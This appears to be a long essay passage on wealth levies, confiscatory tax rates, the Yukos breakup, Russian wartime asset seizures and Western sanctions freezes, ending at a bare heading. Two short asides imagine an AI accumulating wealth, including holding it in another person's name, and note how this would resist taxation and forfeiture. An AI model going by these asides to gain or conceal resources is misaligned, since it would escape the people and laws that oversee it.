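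Inflation also changed who bore the tax. Wholesale prices roughly tripled between 1946 and 1947, while the tax stayed fixed in yen. A family with a million yen in goods that kept up with prices had goods worth 3 million by the time it paid, and the tax took 18 percent of their value. A family with a million yen in frozen deposits lost 54 percent, and inflation then destroyed about two-thirds of the purchasing power of the rest. Landlords had little protection from rising prices, because the land reform made them sell tenanted land to the state at fixed prices. Hirota's *Capital Levy and the Dissolution of Landlordism* studies the levy and the land reform together as causes of the landlords' disappearance as a class. The levy's own share of the damage to Japanese fortunes is difficult to estimate.

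Its timing helped. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, explains that owners cannot avoid a tax by rearranging their assets after the assessment date, so a tax they did not expect, and do not expect to be repeated, should not change their behavior. A government can therefore set a higher rate than it could for a yearly tax. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund concluded, from a 1989 survey by the economist Barry Eichengreen, that most earlier levies had failed because delay gave owners time to hide or move their wealth. O'Donovan and *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) object that Eichengreen left out Europe's levies after 1945, many of which did better. The delay between announcement and assessment also matters for the billionaires leaving California before its 2026 vote on a wealth tax.

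A levy like Japan's supports the remedy reading but gives little support to the incentive reading. It works because owners don't expect it, so it can't discourage them from getting rich beforehand. It would deter only later owners who expected another levy.

### Britain's 98 percent

Britain's Labour government planned a yearly wealth tax in 1974 but never introduced it, and relied on income tax instead. Denis Healey, the chancellor, raised the top rate from 75 to 83 percent in his first budget (Eaton 2012, *Chart of the day*). A 15 percent surcharge on investment income brought the top rate on dividends and interest to 98 percent.

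Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, gives a government estimate that only 30,000 taxpayers, or 0.1 percent of the total, faced that rate, counting married couples as one. They paid it only on the top slice of their income, so their average rates were lower, though still high on the income they declared. The top 1 percent paid 43 percent of their income in income tax and surtax in 1972–73, just before Healey's increase, according to Hansard (1975).

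The income people declared was not all they received. *Why the rich paid less tax in the 1970s* (Tax Policy Associates, 2025) draws on interviews with retired tax officials, advisers and businesspeople about how high earners avoided the rates. Companies gave executives houses, cars and holidays, which the law taxed lightly or not at all, and until 1976 could also lend them large sums without interest. Investors bought schemes that turned income into capital gains, which Britain taxed at 30 percent. Someone who received £10,000 in dividends at the top rate kept £200, but would have kept £7,000 if the money had been a capital gain. Anyone about to sell a company could move abroad, take the gain free of tax and come home the next tax year. Parliament ended that in 1998 by requiring five years away.

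The top 1 percent paid 11 percent of all income tax in 1978–79 and about 29 percent in 2024–25, when the top rate was 45 percent. The comparison exaggerates the failure of the 1970s rates, because the top 1 percent now receive a larger share of national income and governments have taxed them more heavily since the financial crisis. Tax Policy Associates acknowledges both points but argues that they do not fully explain the difference.

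Britain came closer to a levy in 1948 and 1968, when one-time charges on the previous year's investment income raised the combined top rate well above 100 percent. Owners had already received that income and could no longer convert it into another form, so they had to pay part of the bill out of capital. The ordinary top rates lasted until the Conservatives won the 1979 election. They cut the top rate on earnings to 60 percent, leaving 75 percent on investment income, and by 1995–96 the top rate on both was 40 percent, according to Hansard's *Income tax*.

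### Sweden's 102 percent

In March 1976 Astrid Lindgren, the author of the Pippi Longstocking books, published a fairy tale in the newspaper *Expressen* about her own tax rate, which had reached 102 percent. Its heroine, a children's author, earns 2 million kronor and keeps 5,000.

The excess over 100 percent was partly a matter of timing. The self-employed paid social security contributions as well as income tax, and could deduct the contributions only from the following year's income. If an extra 100 kronor of income cost Lindgren 80 in income tax and 22 in contributions, she owed 102 that year, but the deduction saved her about 18 the next, so the true rate was about 84 percent. *Taxation of Swedish Firm Owners* (Henrekson 2017) describes the 102 percent as her average rate, but it makes more sense as a marginal one, since her first kronor were taxed less heavily than her last. In The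 Christian Science Monitor's *Welfare on the Cheap*, an economist at a taxpayers' lobby called her article "formally correct" but pointed out that she could have had a partial refund, which few voters knew. The Social Democrats lost the election that September after 44 years of almost unbroken government, and some observers gave Lindgren part of the credit.

The owners of Swedish companies had more ways to escape high taxes than an author did. Henrekson, a critic of the old system who works at an institute founded by Swedish industry, describes its loopholes in detail. Until 1973 an owner could borrow from his own company without interest, live on the loan, then sell some shares to repay it. From 1967 to 1975 only a tenth of the proceeds from shares held for more than five years was taxable. Some families moved their holdings into tax-exempt foundations, which let them keep control of the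 companies. Other owners emigrated. The central bank allowed 30,000 emigrants to take capital out of the country between 1965 and 1989, and the founders of IKEA and H&M both moved abroad during that period.

Those who stayed needed the central bank's permission to invest abroad. Bengt Nygren had built Europe's largest chain of florists and wanted to open 1,000 shops in France and Germany. The bank refused to let him transfer the money, so he sold the company and moved to Britain. The company went bankrupt five years later.

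Sweden also taxed wealth directly, at a top rate that rose to 2.5 percent in 1971 and briefly to 4 percent in 1983. According to *Swedish Wealth Taxation, 1911–2007* (Du Rietz and Henrekson, 2014), the tax never raised more than 0.4 percent of GDP after the war. This was partly because a rule reduced the bill for owners with little income, and because from 1978 the tax counted unlisted companies at 30 percent of book value. Sweden cut its top rate on wages to about 50 percent in 1991 and taxed capital income at 30 percent, then abolished inheritance tax in 2004 and the wealth tax in 2007. Investors had already made new fortunes in the 1980s, under the old rates, by buying cheap Swedish shares, often with borrowed money.

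### Legal limits on confiscatory taxation

The American rule that the government must pay for property it takes has seldom limited taxes, and European courts have also left governments a lot of room to tax. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the wealth tax in June 1995 because it treated owners unequally. Tax offices valued shares at current prices but land at 1964 prices, so two people with equal fortunes could owe very different amounts. The judges added that owners must be able to pay a yearly wealth tax out of the normal return on their property, and that all taxes together should leave them about half of that return. Parliament did not correct the valuations, and Germany stopped levying the tax in 1997.

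Some lawyers took the remark about half as a ceiling on taxation in general. The court rejected that reading in January 2006, in the case of a businessman who had paid well over half his income in income tax and local trade tax. It held that the constitution's protection of property sets no fixed percentage limit on taxes, but that high earners must still keep a substantial part of what they earn. The constitution also lists one-time levies on wealth among the taxes that the federal government may collect.

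President François Hollande of France promised a 75 percent tax on earnings above €1 million. The Constitutional Council struck it down in December 2012 because it applied to individuals, whereas French income tax applies to households. A couple with one salary of €1.2 million would have paid it, while a couple with two salaries of €900,000 would not. The Council did not say whether 75 percent was too high, but in the same decision it rejected a top rate of just over 75 percent on certain company pensions as excessive. In 2013 the government's legal advisers concluded that two-thirds was the safe maximum for an individual. Parliament then made employers pay the tax for 2013 and 2014, which the Council allowed. In August 2012 the Council had also allowed a one-time surcharge on large fortunes, while warning that a yearly tax at such rates would need a cap linked to income.

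Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, but it also lets states enforce tax laws. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention, has never set a maximum rate. In 2010 Hungary imposed a 98 percent tax on public employees' severance pay above 3.5 million forints. Its Constitutional Court annulled the law, and parliament responded by restricting that court's power over tax cases and passing the tax again. A dismissed civil servant took her case to the European court. Her marginal rate was the same as Britain's in the 1970s, and she lost about 52 percent of the whole payment. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013) the European court ruled in her favor, mainly because the tax had singled out a small group and given her only weeks to adjust. Japan's levy took a larger share and was backdated further, but it applied to everyone above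 the threshold.

### When a tax removes a fortune

Suppose an owner has a fortune of 100 that earns 5 a year. An income tax of 98 percent leaves 0.1 of that, so the fortune almost stops growing but does not shrink. A yearly wealth tax of 2 percent takes 2 of the 5, the same as an income tax of 40 percent. In general, a wealth tax at rate *t* on an asset that returns *r* equals an income tax of *t*/*r*, and it takes more than the whole return only when *t* exceeds *r*.

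Inflation can make ordinary taxes do the same, because they also fall on the part of a profit that only keeps up with prices. Henrekson gives the example of a Swedish company worth 10 million kronor in 1973 that earned a return of 10 percent after inflation, when inflation was 7 percent. Of its profit of 1.7 million, corporate tax took 884,000, dividend tax 612,000 and wealth tax 120,000. Together these came to 95 percent of the profit, or 162 percent of the profit after inflation. The owner became about 6 percent poorer in real terms, and eleven such years would have halved his fortune. But this calculation assumes that he took the whole profit as dividends, and most owners in his position instead left the money in the company or sold the company.

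An heir could not postpone the bill in the same way. Sally Kistner was the largest shareholder in the drug company Astra when she died, with shares worth about 300 million kronor. Inheritance tax, at a top rate of 65 percent, was charged on their value on the day of her death, and selling shares to pay it cost about another 26 percent in capital gains tax. On those figures, a fall of about 13 percent in the share price would leave the estate with nothing. The market fell further before the heirs could sell, and the estate went bankrupt.

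The time allowed for payment can matter as much as the rate. West Germany taxed private wealth at 50 percent after the war but spread the payments over about thirty years, so owners owed less than 2 percent of the original value a year before interest. Most could pay that out of income, so the levy slowed the growth of fortunes without breaking them up. Japan taxed the largest fortunes at higher rates, collected the tax within months and had already frozen deposits. Heavy taxes removed fortunes when they applied to all of an owner's wealth, either at death or at a date already past, and the owner had neither the time to pay out of income nor a way to move the assets. British and Swedish income taxes at most slowed the growth of fortunes, because owners could choose when and in what form they received income.

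An AI that accumulated wealth would be even harder to tax through dividends and estates, since it would have no living expenses and no heirs. A levy on its wealth would not depend on living expenses or heirs.

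## Yukos and the seizure of Russian businessmen's companies

Russia has also used a tax bill to break up a fortune, but it sent the bill to a single company. From 2004 the government pursued Yukos, then the country's largest private oil producer, for back taxes, and by 2007 most of it belonged to Rosneft, the state oil firm. Since 2022 prosecutors have taken hundreds of other companies, usually by suing the owners over an old breach of the law. Such breaches are usually easy to find because many Russian fortunes date from the privatizations of the 1990s.

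### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was short of cash, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election that the Communists looked likely to win. A group of bankers led by Vladimir Potanin offered to lend the government money against shares in some of its largest companies. The government held an auction for each company, and whoever offered the largest loan took the shares as security. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep the loan amount plus 30 percent of any gain. The government did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to companies they controlled.

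A bank that ran an auction could also bid in it through a front company. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, ran the auction of Yukos in December 1995. Three rival banks said they would bid more, but the organizers excluded them because part of their deposit was in government bonds instead of cash. A company acting for Menatep won 45 percent of Yukos for a loan of $159 million, only $9 million above the minimum. It won another 33 percent in an investment tender held at the same time, bringing the cost of the two stakes to about $309 million. Within two years investors valued Yukos at several billion dollars.

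Critics say that the auctions were rigged and that, because the banks held large government deposits, the state may in effect have borrowed its own money. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that the prices were in line with international practice, that Soviet-era managers gained more from privatization than the bankers did, and that the bankers' companies later did much better than comparable state firms. Yeltsin had authorized the scheme by decree, and the state let the results stand for years, but an owner with a doubtful title depends on the state's tolerance. By the usual account, President Vladimir Putin let leading businessmen know in 2000 that he would not reopen the privatizations if they stayed out of politics. This understanding was unwritten, and no owner could have enforced it.

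### The breakup of Yukos

Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, complained to Putin about official corruption at a televised meeting in February 2003, and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. On October 25, 2003, armed agents boarded his jet at Novosibirsk airport and arrested him on charges that included fraud and tax evasion. Days later prosecutors froze about 40 percent of Yukos's shares. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody, until Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

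The tax claims concerned a practice that other Russian oil companies also used. Yukos sold its oil at low prices to trading companies in low-tax regions such as Mordovia, and the traders resold it at the market price. If a trader bought a barrel for $10 and resold it for $25, the $15 profit was taxed at the low regional rate. In April 2004 the tax ministry declared the traders a sham and billed Yukos about $3.4 billion for the year 2000. Bills for later years and heavy penalties brought the total to more than $20 billion. A large part was value-added tax on exports, which Russia normally exempts. The traders had filed the exemption forms, but the ministry refused to accept them on behalf of Yukos, even though it now treated Yukos as the real exporter. Meanwhile, court orders barred the company from selling assets to pay the bills.

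Bailiffs then put Yuganskneftegaz, which pumped about 60 percent of Yukos's oil, up for auction. The investment bank Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein, working for the justice ministry, had valued it at $18.6 billion to $21.1 billion before subtracting its tax debts. Gazprom, the state gas company, planned to buy it, but Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston, and an American judge barred Gazprom and its lenders from taking part. At the auction on December 19, 2004, the only bid, about $9.35 billion, came from Baikalfinansgrup, a company apparently unknown in the oil business that was registered about two weeks earlier in the provincial city of Tver. Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup within days. The Moscow Times, in *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026), puts Rosneft's discount at over 60 percent, but against the bank's valuation it was 50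 to 56 percent.

The sale did not clear the debt. In 2006 a group of Western banks with an unpaid loan to Yukos petitioned for its bankruptcy. Rosneft bought the loan from them, and a Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt that August. Rosneft acquired most of the remaining assets, and Yukos ceased to exist in November 2007.

Two international bodies disagreed about whether this was tax collection or expropriation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had been entitled to act against the tax schemes and that Yukos had not proved a political motive. It objected to some of the penalties and to the haste of the enforcement, and in July 2014 it ordered Russia to pay the shareholders about €1.9 billion. In the same month an arbitral tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and acquire its assets, and it awarded about twenty times as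 much.

### The $50 billion award

The main owners could go to arbitration because they held their shares through three companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. That made them foreign investors under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects investment in energy. Russia had signed the treaty without ratifying it, but the tribunal held that Russia had agreed to apply it in the meantime. The awards of July 18, 2014 totaled just over $50 billion, the largest sum ever in investment treaty arbitration according to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*. The tribunal estimated the loss at about $67 billion and deducted a quarter because the owners' misuse of the low-tax regions had helped cause the claims.

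Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards because the tribunal had its legal seat in The Hague. A district court annulled them in 2016, ruling that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate, but an appeal court restored them in 2020. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected most of Russia's objections but referred its claim that the shareholders had won by fraud to an Amsterdam court, which dismissed it in 2024. The Supreme Court ended the case in the shareholders' favor in October 2025. With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, and its only remaining option is to contest enforcement in each country separately, as the business daily Kommersant (2026) points out.

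In London, Russia argued that Yukos's owners had obtained the company by bribery in the 1990s. Judge Robert Bright ruled on March 2, 2026, that this would be no defense even if Russia could prove it. WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026) explains his reasoning that the arbitrators, not the court enforcing their award, should decide how an investor obtained the investment. He made an exception only for the shareholders' legal costs, about $50 million. So the dispute over loans for shares, which made Yukos vulnerable in Russia, has not yet helped Russia abroad.

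The shareholders are still a long way from getting paid. In October 2026 the English Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million in security for its appeal. The judges saw a "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost (Simson, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, 2026). In November a federal court in Washington paused the American enforcement suit over the shareholders' objections (Dreid, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, 2026). A Washington appeals court is deciding a parallel case.

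The shareholders have so far recovered about $1.9 million, or three cents for every thousand dollars owed, The Moscow Times reports. Most of it came from the sale of 18 vodka trademarks in the Benelux countries. Since 2020, Russia's Constitutional Court has allowed the government to disregard the decisions of international bodies, according to Charter97's *Акционеры ЮКОСа могут взыскать с России компенсацию в размере $65 миллиардов* (2026). The state has had Yukos's oil fields for two decades and has paid almost no compensation.

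### Lawsuits instead of tax bills

After Yukos, the state occasionally took other large companies. In 2014 a court took the oil company Bashneft from the conglomerate Sistema, and Rosneft bought it two years later. Since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, prosecutors have seized companies on a much larger scale. They sue the owner in a civil court for the whole company, and the state pays nothing for it.

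Some suits challenge old privatizations. Prosecutors might argue, for instance, that a regional office sold a factory in 1993 when only the federal government had the authority, so the sale was void. Time limits gave owners little protection, because prosecutors could claim that the limitation period began only when they discovered the fault. Since June 2026 a law has barred such suits more than ten years after the property left state ownership. The value of assets the state gained through these suits had already fallen from 194 billion rubles in 2024 to 6 billion in 2025, according to figures from the Moscow law firm NSP, which Kommersant reported in *Активы пошли другим путем* (Assets Took a Different Path, 2026).

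Prosecutors have turned to corruption suits, which the ten-year limit does not cover. Russian law forbids officials and legislators to run businesses. If an owner did so while in office, prosecutors can claim the company as the proceeds of corruption, including shares in relatives' names, without first obtaining a criminal conviction. Many rich Russians could face such suits. News Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) reports that five of the country's 20 richest people have worked in the ruling system or still do.

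Prosecutors can also use a 2008 law that requires foreign investors to get permission before taking control of a strategic company. They argue that a Russian with a second passport or a foreign residence permit counts as a foreign investor. Another charge is "extremism", which can mean support for Ukraine and, like corruption, has no time limit. UNN's *In 2025, Russia nationalized private assets worth over 3 trillion rubles* reports the view of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that the courts follow political decisions. The service is hardly neutral, but the speed of some cases supports its view.

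### An airport, a gold mine and a sugar producer

Prosecutors used the residence argument against Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports. They claimed that its owner, Dmitry Kamenshchik, was a foreign investor because he had residence abroad, and a court transferred the airport to the state in June 2025. Kommersant quotes a valuation of more than 1 trillion rubles. In the first half of 2026, companies linked to Sheremetyevo, a rival airport, bought Domodedovo for $873.2 million, according to the news agency RBC in *Изъятия в пользу государства обеспечили более 40% российского рынка M&A* on Mail.ru (2026). The price was roughly a fifteenth of the valuation.

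Konstantin Strukov controlled Yuzhuralzoloto, one of Russia's largest gold miners, and was deputy speaker of a regional parliament. On July 2, 2025, security forces searched the company's offices. Three days later bailiffs boarded his private jet before it could leave for Turkey and took his passport. On July 11 a court gave the state 67.2 percent of the company. Babel's *A billionaireʼs passport was taken from his own plane* reports that the state put this stake and related assets up for auction in June 2026 at 162 billion rubles. After several failed attempts to sell them, it accepted 93.2 billion from one of Ruslan Baysarov's companies. Babel describes Baysarov as close to the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov.

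The largest case so far is Rusagro, a major producer of sugar and pork. Its founder, Vadim Moshkovich, sat in the upper house of parliament from 2006 to 2014, and prosecutors said he had unlawfully engaged in business while holding the seat. Rusagro's holding company was in Cyprus until early 2025, when the state forced it to move to Russia. Police detained Moshkovich that March on fraud charges, which he denies. A court took 68 percent of the company in May 2026, though Kommersant reports that one co-owner later got part of the stake back. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) gives the Interior Ministry's figure of 550 billion rubles for the assets linked to Moshkovich, while Babel values the 68 percent stake at only 67 billion. The ministry may have counted property outside the company, but the difference is very large.

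Some of the high valuations come from the prosecutors themselves. In July 2026 the prosecutor general dismissed Sergei Bochkarev, the official who had run the seizures. According to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026), Kommersant's sources said that his methods had inflated the values in court filings and left other agencies struggling with the results. Even when courts rule within days, the state can take much longer to get control of a business. The prosecutor general had complained in May that bailiffs were slow to carry out judgments. Some former owners kept receiving income from property they had lost in court, and other assets decayed for lack of upkeep.

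### How much the state has taken

NSP counts about 6.5 trillion rubles of assets taken between 2022 and July 2026, or roughly $80 billion to $90 billion. Later press reports give higher totals. NV's *No one is safe* (2026), which mostly relays a Wall Street Journal article of November 2026, gives over 7 trillion. Digi24's *Rusia a confiscat de la privați aproape o mie de miliarde* (2026) gives 7.6 trillion and quotes the head of the state property agency as saying that more than 800 companies have changed hands. For 2025 alone, NSP counts 3.1 trillion and the prosecutor general 2.5 trillion.

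AK&M, a Moscow agency that tracks mergers and acquisitions, counts seizures as deals. RBC published AK&M's figures for the first half of 2026, and the Wall Street Journal used the agency's yearly shares.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption suits (NSP) | 13 | 45 | 54 (Jan–Aug) |
| Assets taken in those suits, rubles (NSP) | 155 billion | nearly 1.2 trillion | 745 billion (Jan–Aug) |
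| Businesses seized (AK&M) | 10 | 24 | 15 (Jan–June) |
| Value of those businesses (AK&M) | $3.89 billion | $11.03 billion | $10.16 billion (Jan–June) |
| Share of all mergers and acquisitions by value (AK&M) | 7% | over 20% | 42% (Jan–June) |

NSP finds that seizures of all kinds fell to 980 billion rubles in January–August 2026, from about 2 trillion in the same months of 2025, but AK&M finds that they rose two and a half times in the first half of the year. The difference seems to come from a few very large cases. Domodedovo, at 1 trillion rubles, exceeds AK&M's total for 2025, so AK&M must have valued it much lower or left it out. In 2026 Rusagro makes up $7.7 billion of AK&M's $10.16 billion total. If it were valued at 67 billion rubles, the figure Babel gives, seizures would come to about 19 percent of the market instead of 42. The Journal's figure of about 40 percent for 2026 has the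 same weakness. The number of corruption suits, which does not depend on valuations, has clearly grown, and NSP thinks its count is incomplete.

A partner at NSP told Kommersant that the total fell partly because the state had already claimed most of the biggest targets. Prosecutors now also pursue former officials of modest wealth and file follow-up suits for the property of people connected to earlier defendants. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state seizes assets worth over €25bn from privately owned companies* (2025) reports that the state has also taken patents, chiefly for military inventions, because the defense ministry prefers this to paying to use them.

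### Loyalty and "voluntary" payments

Khodorkovsky had opposed Putin, so other businessmen could hope that staying loyal would protect them. Many of those who recently lost their companies were loyal. Strukov belonged to the ruling party and held a state decoration. Moshkovich was in the Kremlin with Putin on the day of the invasion and never spoke against the war. Putin refused when Moshkovich's acquaintances asked him to intervene, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Charter97 in *Российские власти изъяли $10 млрд активов за полгода* (2026).

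In 2024 prosecutors sued for Makfa, Russia's largest pasta maker, and 26 related companies, which they valued at 46 billion rubles. They had the owners' assets frozen up to a limit of 100 trillion rubles, more than all the rubles in the Russian economy, which let bailiffs block whatever they found. According to Babel, the owners tried to protect themselves by offering the state 10 billion rubles at once and another billion a year for purposes connected with the war. The state refused and took the companies.

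Arnold Khachaturov of Cedar, a research center on Russia, told the Journal that more than 90 percent of the seized assets end up with state corporations or Putin's old friends. The economist Andrei Yakovlev, whom Mint quotes from the same article, says that "the pie is shrinking" and the groups closest to the Kremlin want the rest. If so, officials and businessmen may start some cases because they want the company, whatever its owner has done. This threat may discourage people from owning a large company in Russia, but it gives existing owners little reason to behave as the state wishes. Owners who dissent openly still risk more. Oleg Tinkov, who condemned the invasion, sold his bank for far less than it was worth and left the country, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts.

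In March 2026 the news site The Bell reported that Putin had asked businessmen at a closed meeting to help finance the war. The Kremlin denied this, and its spokesman said that a businessman had proposed the contributions and Putin had welcomed the idea. Suleiman Kerimov reportedly offered up to 100 billion rubles, though Avaz's *Kremlj negira da je Putin tražio doprinos od kompanija* notes that French media could not independently confirm this. Meduza's *Putin reportedly asked Russian business leaders to help fund the war* (2026) reports that companies had paid 384 billion rubles by mid-August and that the government expected 471.4 billion for the year, compared with 251.3 billion in 2025.

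These totals mix gifts with mandatory payments that companies make when they sell assets in Russia. Vedomosti, a Russian business paper, reported that most of the 2026 money came after March, which suggests the appeal had some effect. The budget forecasts only 1.9 billion rubles a year for 2027 to 2029, so the finance ministry does not count on the gifts continuing. A payer gets no binding promise in return, and the Makfa case shows that prosecutors can refuse even a generous offer.

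### Foreign companies

The mandatory payments come mostly from foreign firms. More than a thousand Western companies left Russia after the invasion, and the government set the terms on which they could sell. Since October 2024 a seller from an "unfriendly" country has had to accept a discount of at least 60 percent, and 35 percent of the market value goes to the state budget. A subsidiary worth $100 million can therefore sell for at most $40 million, of which the seller may keep as little as $5 million.

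Foreign firms that were slow to leave Russia risked losing control of their businesses before they could go. A decree of April 2023 allowed the state to place foreign-owned assets under "temporary management", which leaves the title with the owner but lets the state choose the managers. That summer Putin imposed it on the Russian units of Danone, the French dairy company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer. Both had already found buyers, according to RUSI's *Raiding in Russia's Wartime Economy*. Mint reports that the authorities have also taken over the local assets of other companies, including Nestlé, Auchan, Japan Tobacco, Metro and Aptar. A decree of August 2026 extended temporary control to refineries, communications systems and other critical infrastructure, Russian-owned or foreign, if the owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones. NV counts at least 167 facilities at risk.

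Russian courts have also taken money from Western banks. In May 2024 they seized more than €700 million from three of them after sanctions stopped a construction project, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. A decree that month let the courts use American property in Russia to compensate people for assets seized in the United States. Russian courts have since ruled against Euroclear and the Austrian bank Raiffeisen, whose Russian subsidiary had to pay damages over shares that the EU had frozen. Unlike Yukos's shareholders, Russian claimants can collect without a foreign court's help if the defendant still has assets in Russia.

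## Western freezes on Russian oligarchs' assets since 2022

On February 28, 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine, the European Union froze all the assets that Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, leading shareholders of Russia's Alfa-Bank, owned on its territory. No court had heard a case against either of them. Other owners lost the use of villas, yachts and bank accounts just as quickly, but nearly five years later Western governments have confiscated very little.

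### From a list to a blocked account

A freeze starts when the executive puts a person on a sanctions list. In the EU, all member governments must agree, and the listing takes effect on publication in the EU's Official Journal. A British minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is involved in Russia's actions or benefits from its government. In March 2022 Parliament also let ministers copy an ally's listing for 56 days before they had to rely on their own evidence. In the United States, the Treasury lists people under a 1977 law on emergency economic powers. None of these procedures requires a criminal charge, and the owner usually gets no warning.

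Private firms carry out most of the freezing. Banks check their customers against the sanctions list and block the accounts that match, and registries refuse to record the sale of a listed person's house, ship or shares. The EU's Regulation 269/2014 also forbids anyone to make money available to a listed person, so a tenant can pay rent to a listed landlord only into a frozen account. American banks have ten business days to report what they have blocked. Since June 2022 the British Treasury has been able to fine firms that break the rules unknowingly, which gives them a reason to block doubtful cases too. Owners must apply for a license to use frozen money for food or lawyers.

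A government can therefore freeze a fortune without knowing where it is, as long as the institutions that hold it know whose it is.

### Ownership and control

Rich people rarely hold much in their own names, so a freeze also has to cover companies and trusts. Under the American rule, a company is blocked if sanctioned people together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other blocked companies. Two sanctioned brothers with 30 percent each would meet this threshold. If a sanctioned man owns half of a holding company that owns half of a hotel, the hotel is also blocked, although his share of its profits is only a quarter.

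The EU and Britain use similar ownership thresholds but add a test of control, which is met if a listed person can get his way in a company whatever his share of it. This test is harder to apply. In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked that, read literally, it might mean Putin controls every company in Russia. A month later the High Court read it more narrowly, asking whether a listed person was actually directing the company rather than whether he could start to.

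Owners try to get under these thresholds. On the day the EU sanctioned the steel magnate Alexei Mordashov, a large stake in the travel company TUI passed from one of his companies to one that TUI later linked to Marina Mordashova. The EU sanctioned her that June. The same month, the US Treasury blocked a Delaware trust worth more than $1 billion because it concluded that Suleiman Kerimov had an interest in the trust. Kerimov later reportedly offered to help pay for the war. The trust had been investing in large American companies through layers of shell companies since 2017.

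### How much governments froze

EU member states had reported about €25 billion in frozen private assets by 2025. The British Treasury counted £18.4 billion by October 2022 and £22.7 billion a year later. The US Treasury does not seem to publish a comparable total, but a joint task force of the G7 countries, the European Commission and Australia reported in March 2023 that its members had frozen more than $58 billion. All these figures depend on what firms report and on prices at the time, and they include the assets of sanctioned banks and companies as well as individuals.

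Forbes reports in *Zapljena jahti ruskih oligarha pretvorila se u skupi fijasko* that eleven governments froze or detained at least 20 of the yachts, worth about $4.3 billion at the time. They have since confiscated four, sold three of those, and quietly returned two others. Forbes also estimates that governments have confiscated about 5 percent of the $58 billion. That would be almost $3 billion, much more than the four yachts can account for.

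### Why confiscation is harder

Courts accept a freeze without a trial because it is meant to be temporary, and an owner who comes off the sanctions list gets his property back. Constitutions and human rights treaties usually require a government to prove in court that property came from a crime or was used in one before confiscating it, and being rich and on good terms with Putin is not a crime.

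Governments have tried to make evading the freeze a crime that can justify confiscation. Since July 2022, people on the EU list have had to declare their assets in the EU, and hiding one counts as a breach of sanctions. A 2024 directive required every member state to make such breaches criminal. American prosecutors took the same approach against Konstantin Malofeyev, a Russian media owner, and won a court order forfeiting $5.4 million, which the United States passed on to Ukraine in 2023.

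Canada went further in June 2022 by allowing forfeiture without a crime. Its government can order the seizure of a listed person's property and then ask a judge to forfeit it. The judge need only find that the listed person owns or controls the property named in the order. In December the government announced its first target, $26 million held by Granite Capital Holdings, a company belonging to Roman Abramovich, who made his fortune in oil. The next was a Russian cargo plane stranded in Toronto. Neither had been forfeited by mid-2025.

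Forbes estimates that maintaining the frozen yachts has cost about $390 million in four years, nearly $100 million of it in Italy. The United States has spent about $14 million on the *Tango*, a $90 million yacht in Mallorca. A Croatian court stopped one sale of the *Royal Romance*, a yacht linked to the pro-Russian Ukrainian politician Viktor Medvedchuk, because there was no formally recognized indictment. Votat, in *Royal Romance and the price of Europe's sanctions success*, estimates that the yacht costs €20 million a year to hold. Votat auctions seized yachts and so has an interest in how governments sell them, but the legal obstacle she describes is real.

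### The *Amadea*

The *Amadea*, a 348-foot yacht, is one of the few large assets that a Western government has taken from seizure to sale. Fiji seized it in 2022 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said it belonged to Kerimov, who had been under US sanctions since 2018. Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of Rosneft who was not under US sanctions, said it was his.

The government brought a civil forfeiture case, which is filed against the property itself and requires no conviction. It claimed that payments for the yacht's upkeep had violated the sanctions. AiSeek's *Ford O'Brien Landy petitions Supreme Court over $250 million yacht forfeiture rule* (2026) puts the payments at about $1.2 million, so the owner could lose the whole yacht over less than 1 percent of its value.

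Khudainatov first had to show that he had enough of an interest in the yacht to contest the case. A New York court found it more likely than not that he was a *straw owner*, someone who holds title for another person, and threw out his claim. The judge added, though the ruling did not require it, that members of Kerimov's family had enjoyed the other rights of an owner since an agreement in September 2021. The government then won without having to prove the sanctions breach against an opponent. The appeals court upheld the ruling on June 1, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Lohier. That autumn, Khudainatov asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Lyskawa, *Russian Billionaire Takes Yacht Forfeiture Suit To High Court*, November 2, 2026). American appeals courts are split on whether title alone is enough to contest a forfeiture. The question would matter for an AI whose wealth is in somebody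 else's name, because under the New York rule the nominal owner could not contest a forfeiture with title alone.

The government auctioned the yacht in the fall of 2025 without waiting for the appeal. The son of a Dubai property developer bought it for $187 million. The government had once valued it at more than $300 million, and an independent valuation in 2024 put it at $230 million. CNBC's *Megayacht Amadea sold for $187 million to Dubai billionaire with Trump ties* estimates that upkeep cost $36 million, which would leave about $151 million. None of the money from any of the yachts appears to have reached Ukraine, according to Forbes.

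### The money from Chelsea

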